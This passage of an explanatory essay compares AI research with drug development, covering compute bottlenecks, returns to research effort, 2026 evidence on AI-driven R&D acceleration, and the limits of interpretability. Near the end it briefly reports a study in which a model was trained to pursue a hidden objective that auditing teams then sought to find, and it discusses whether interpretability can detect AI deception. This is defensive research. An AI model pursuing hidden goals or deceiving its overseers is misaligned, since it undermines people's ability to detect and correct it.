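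Developers can avoid this problem when they improve a model they have already trained, because they can test the change on a copy of the full-size model. This is like trying a drug on an exact duplicate of the patient. For new designs and new ways of training from scratch, they still have to rely on small runs or pay for large ones.

### The computing bottleneck

AI research needs chips for experiments, as drug research needs patients for trials. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, a day. An AI model uses about 500,000 tokens to do work that takes a human researcher a day. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of roughly 20 million researchers, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power than current models. Cognitive labour would suddenly be plentiful, but the more chips OpenAI used for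 it, the fewer it would have for experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between cognitive labour and computing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace people with computing should respond by buying far more computing per employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio. Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, computing per employee rose by about 2.6%. On this estimate, AI researchers could make up for a shortage of computing quite easily.

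Then they changed one assumption. Suppose that what matters is the number of experiments at close to the size of the best current models:

number of large experiments = *x* × computing for research ÷ computing for one full training run

Here *x* measures how much researchers can learn from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the size is as informative as a full one, *x* is 1,000. If a company's computing grows tenfold but its full training runs also become ten times as large, it has ten times as much of this input in the first model and no more than before in the second. When Whitfill and Wu fitted the second model, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional large experiments.

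The second estimate, like the first, deserves little confidence. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. That ratio comes from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Because they applied it to every company and year, the number of large experiments never varies in their data, even though it is the input that the model is about. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. They also had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and their staff numbers include people in sales and operations.

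The two results differ because the first model counts computing as an input, while the second counts large experiments. As long as *x* stays fixed, its size affects neither the estimated elasticity nor the conditions for runaway progress. But *x* is the AI version of predictive validity, and if AI researchers learned to get more out of small runs, *x* would rise and ease the bottleneck.

Between these extremes, small differences in the elasticity have large effects. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought considers a value of about 0.83 in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* With computing fixed, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast. At an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights on the two inputs, they would make it only twice as fast. Computing can therefore be a bottleneck and still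 allow a large acceleration.

History offers some evidence against a very low elasticity. Computing per researcher has grown by orders of magnitude since the early 2010s, and the extra computing clearly wasn't wasted for lack of people. But this argument is much weaker if large experiments are what matter, because training runs grew too.

### When would progress feed on itself?

Even with plenty of computing, AI research could slow down because ideas get harder to find, as they did in medicine. Economists measure the returns to research effort with a number called *r*. Doubling the total research effort multiplies the quality of AI software by 2 to the power *r*. Researchers usually measure quality as efficiency, meaning how little computing a given level of performance requires.

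The threshold is 1 because, once AI does all AI research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is 1, each doubling of research effort doubles the workforce, which is just enough to keep progress steady. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling of effort multiplies the workforce by 2.8, so the next doubling comes sooner. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling of effort multiplies the workforce by only 1.6, and progress gradually slows.

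Chan and colleagues put this into an equation. Let A be the quality of the software. Then, with AI doing all the research,

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β), and r = λ ÷ β

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much additional researchers speed up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Averaging three published estimates gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recent trends suggest, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. This assumes full automation at the start and no shortage of computing or data.

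The three estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central values of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Tadepalli lists two of them beside other estimates:

| Area of software | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues, 2024 |
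| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Efficiency of AI models, mainly in use | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Three of the four ranges include 1, so the data alone do not establish which side of the threshold AI research is on. Ho and Whitfill say this is because they used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort, which misses ideas that come from other fields. For example, language models rely on a technique that came largely from computer vision, but a count of papers about language leaves that work out.

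They also tried a different method, based on OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. They put the growth rate of software efficiency at 1.1, of computing at 1.3 and of staff at 0.85 (on a logarithmic scale, per year), and gave computing about two-thirds of the weight. Their figures work out to

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

A more damaging objection appears in their appendix. In the past, the number of researchers and the amount of computing grew together, but in an intelligence explosion only the number of AI researchers would rise sharply. If computing contributes two-thirds of research effort and stays fixed, only a third of the measured returns remain. The estimate for language models then falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all the others are also below 1.

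That correction assumes an elasticity of exactly 1 between labour and computing. At Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate, AI researchers could eventually replace the missing computing, so the correction would not apply in the long run. At an elasticity below 1, progress could not keep accelerating unless ideas became easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. We therefore can't conclude much from an estimate of *r* without also estimating the elasticity.

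Other errors could push *r* either way. Some past gains in software may have depended on growth in computing, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after the main training stage, which would make the estimates too low. The equation itself comes from economies in which inputs grow by a few per cent a year. It implies that an infinite number of AI researchers would make infinite progress at once, even though some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

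Tadepalli's simulations, which vary the uncertain inputs, produce a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, and the model leaves out any shortage of computing for experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest a better way to study this bottleneck, which is to randomly give researchers different amounts of computing and compare what they discover. This would be similar to a clinical trial, but the results would not take five years.

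### The evidence from late 2026

The leading companies reported different experiences in autumn 2026. Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google DeepMind attributed an unusually high score for Gemini 4 Argon to more computing and organisational investment.

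In an interview on 29 November, however, the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). The situation may have changed in the weeks after the October report, or AI may be doing much of the work without yet raising the overall pace. The October report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it gave measurements.

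Anthropic's progress, by contrast, had roughly doubled in speed, according to an outside assessment by METR that Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR compared the recent pace with that between March 2024 and October 2025, and gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check these conclusions.

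The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains to work through problems at length. AI agents were then too weak to have caused this speedup. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models also doubled just once, about a year after OpenAI's, so Anthropic may simply have adopted the same kind of training later.

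The dates give this objection some support. Chan and colleagues report that in March 2026, months after the acceleration began, AI completed only 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with no more than high-level supervision. By August the share was 26%. However, AI can help a great deal before it works alone, and it wrote a growing share of Anthropic's code throughout 2025.

If AI did cause the doubling, the doubling is evidence about how much computing power limits research. An elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between thinking and computing, with equal weights, would cap the gain from unlimited thinking at 1.35 times, which is less than a doubling. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the doubling rules out strong versions of the computing bottleneck, but that computing could still become the limit later. Even the first conclusion needs some caution,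 because the companies' computing power was also growing.

METR also measures what AI models can do by themselves. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, time horizons would reach a month of full-time work around September 2027.

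Models are doing less well on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next is more like these tasks than like fixing a program, so Lambert's doubts about messy research still have some force, and the next weak link might be judgement rather than computing.

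OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, argues that people, rather than AI, may be responsible for most of the speedup. On this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training, then caught up by applying two years of human research at once and doing larger training runs. The faster period covers only a few months of data, which is too little to rule this out.

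Loss is also a surrogate endpoint. Like the shrinking of a tumour, a fall in loss is not yet the result that people want. Broader indexes of capability show no similar break in the trend, and METR has suggested that models may differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and error.

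Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that better algorithms have contributed more than computing to the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had tended to assume. Yet he calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true if computing matters mainly for finding better algorithms, not for the final training run. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, modest final runs would ease the bottleneck, because if computing for research doubles while the size of a full run stays the same, a company can run twice as many full-size experiments.

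Forecasters read this evidence differently. Chan and colleagues extrapolate that by mid-2028 AI could complete AI research projects lasting several months. Ege Erdil, whose team made the chess estimate, expects a longer wait. He gave a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026. His median date for full automation was 2040.

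A twofold speed-up at one company, with a disputed cause, is much smaller than the tenfold speed-up that Amodei predicts for biology. It would still be larger than the one that Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, hopes for in drug development, which works out to 1.5 times.

### Capability without understanding

Companies made AI models much more capable without knowing how the models work inside, as psychiatrists used lithium without knowing how it calms mania. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. Their work resembles neuroscience, but they have much better access to what they study. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, a 2021 note by Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, points out that researchers can record every artificial neuron, that they have the complete wiring with the strength of each connection, and that laboratories around the world can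 study exactly the same network.

If poor access were neuroscience's only obstacle, interpretability should have advanced much faster. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks interpretability's results have been poor. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott argued that a large network, like other complex systems, may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They would rather study broad patterns of activity across many neurons than trace individual mechanisms.

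One of their examples is a 2023 Google DeepMind study of a model with 70 billion connection strengths. The team found parts of the network that pick the right letter in multiple-choice questions, but its explanation only partly held when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with other labels. In 2025 another Google DeepMind team tested sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that splits a network's activity into features that people can name. A simple classifier trained on the raw activity was better at detecting harmful requests, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Virtual cells likewise did no better than a simple sum.

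Defenders can point to some real explanations. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues fully worked out how a small network had learned to do a kind of clock arithmetic by rotating points around circles. In 2025 Anthropic traced how a Claude model, asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, first represented Texas and then arrived at Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. Few experiments on a living brain can establish a cause so clearly. But Anthropic said its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

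Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, accepts part of the criticism. In May 2025 he argued that interpretability will not reliably reveal whether an AI model is deceiving people, but that it can still be a useful safeguard alongside others. An experiment at Anthropic that year supports this modest claim. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internals and training data. The successful teams also searched the training data, so interpretability explains only part of their success.

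Hendrycks's criticism and the experiment on the game console's chip both support the claim that having complete access to a system is not the same as understanding it. But neither shows that developers must understand an AI system to make it more capable. They can train a network on new examples, measure whether it improved, and repeat.

Understanding how a model works matters more when a company wants to predict its behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to give models good behaviour, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Drug developers face a similar problem when compounds work in one strain of mouse but fail in patients. Understanding the mechanism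 behind a change in a model's behaviour could help AI developers predict where the change will carry over.

AI scientists could speed up interpretability too, since its experiments are fast and need no patients. But a computer can easily score how well a model predicts text, while nobody has an equally simple score for whether an explanation of the model is true.
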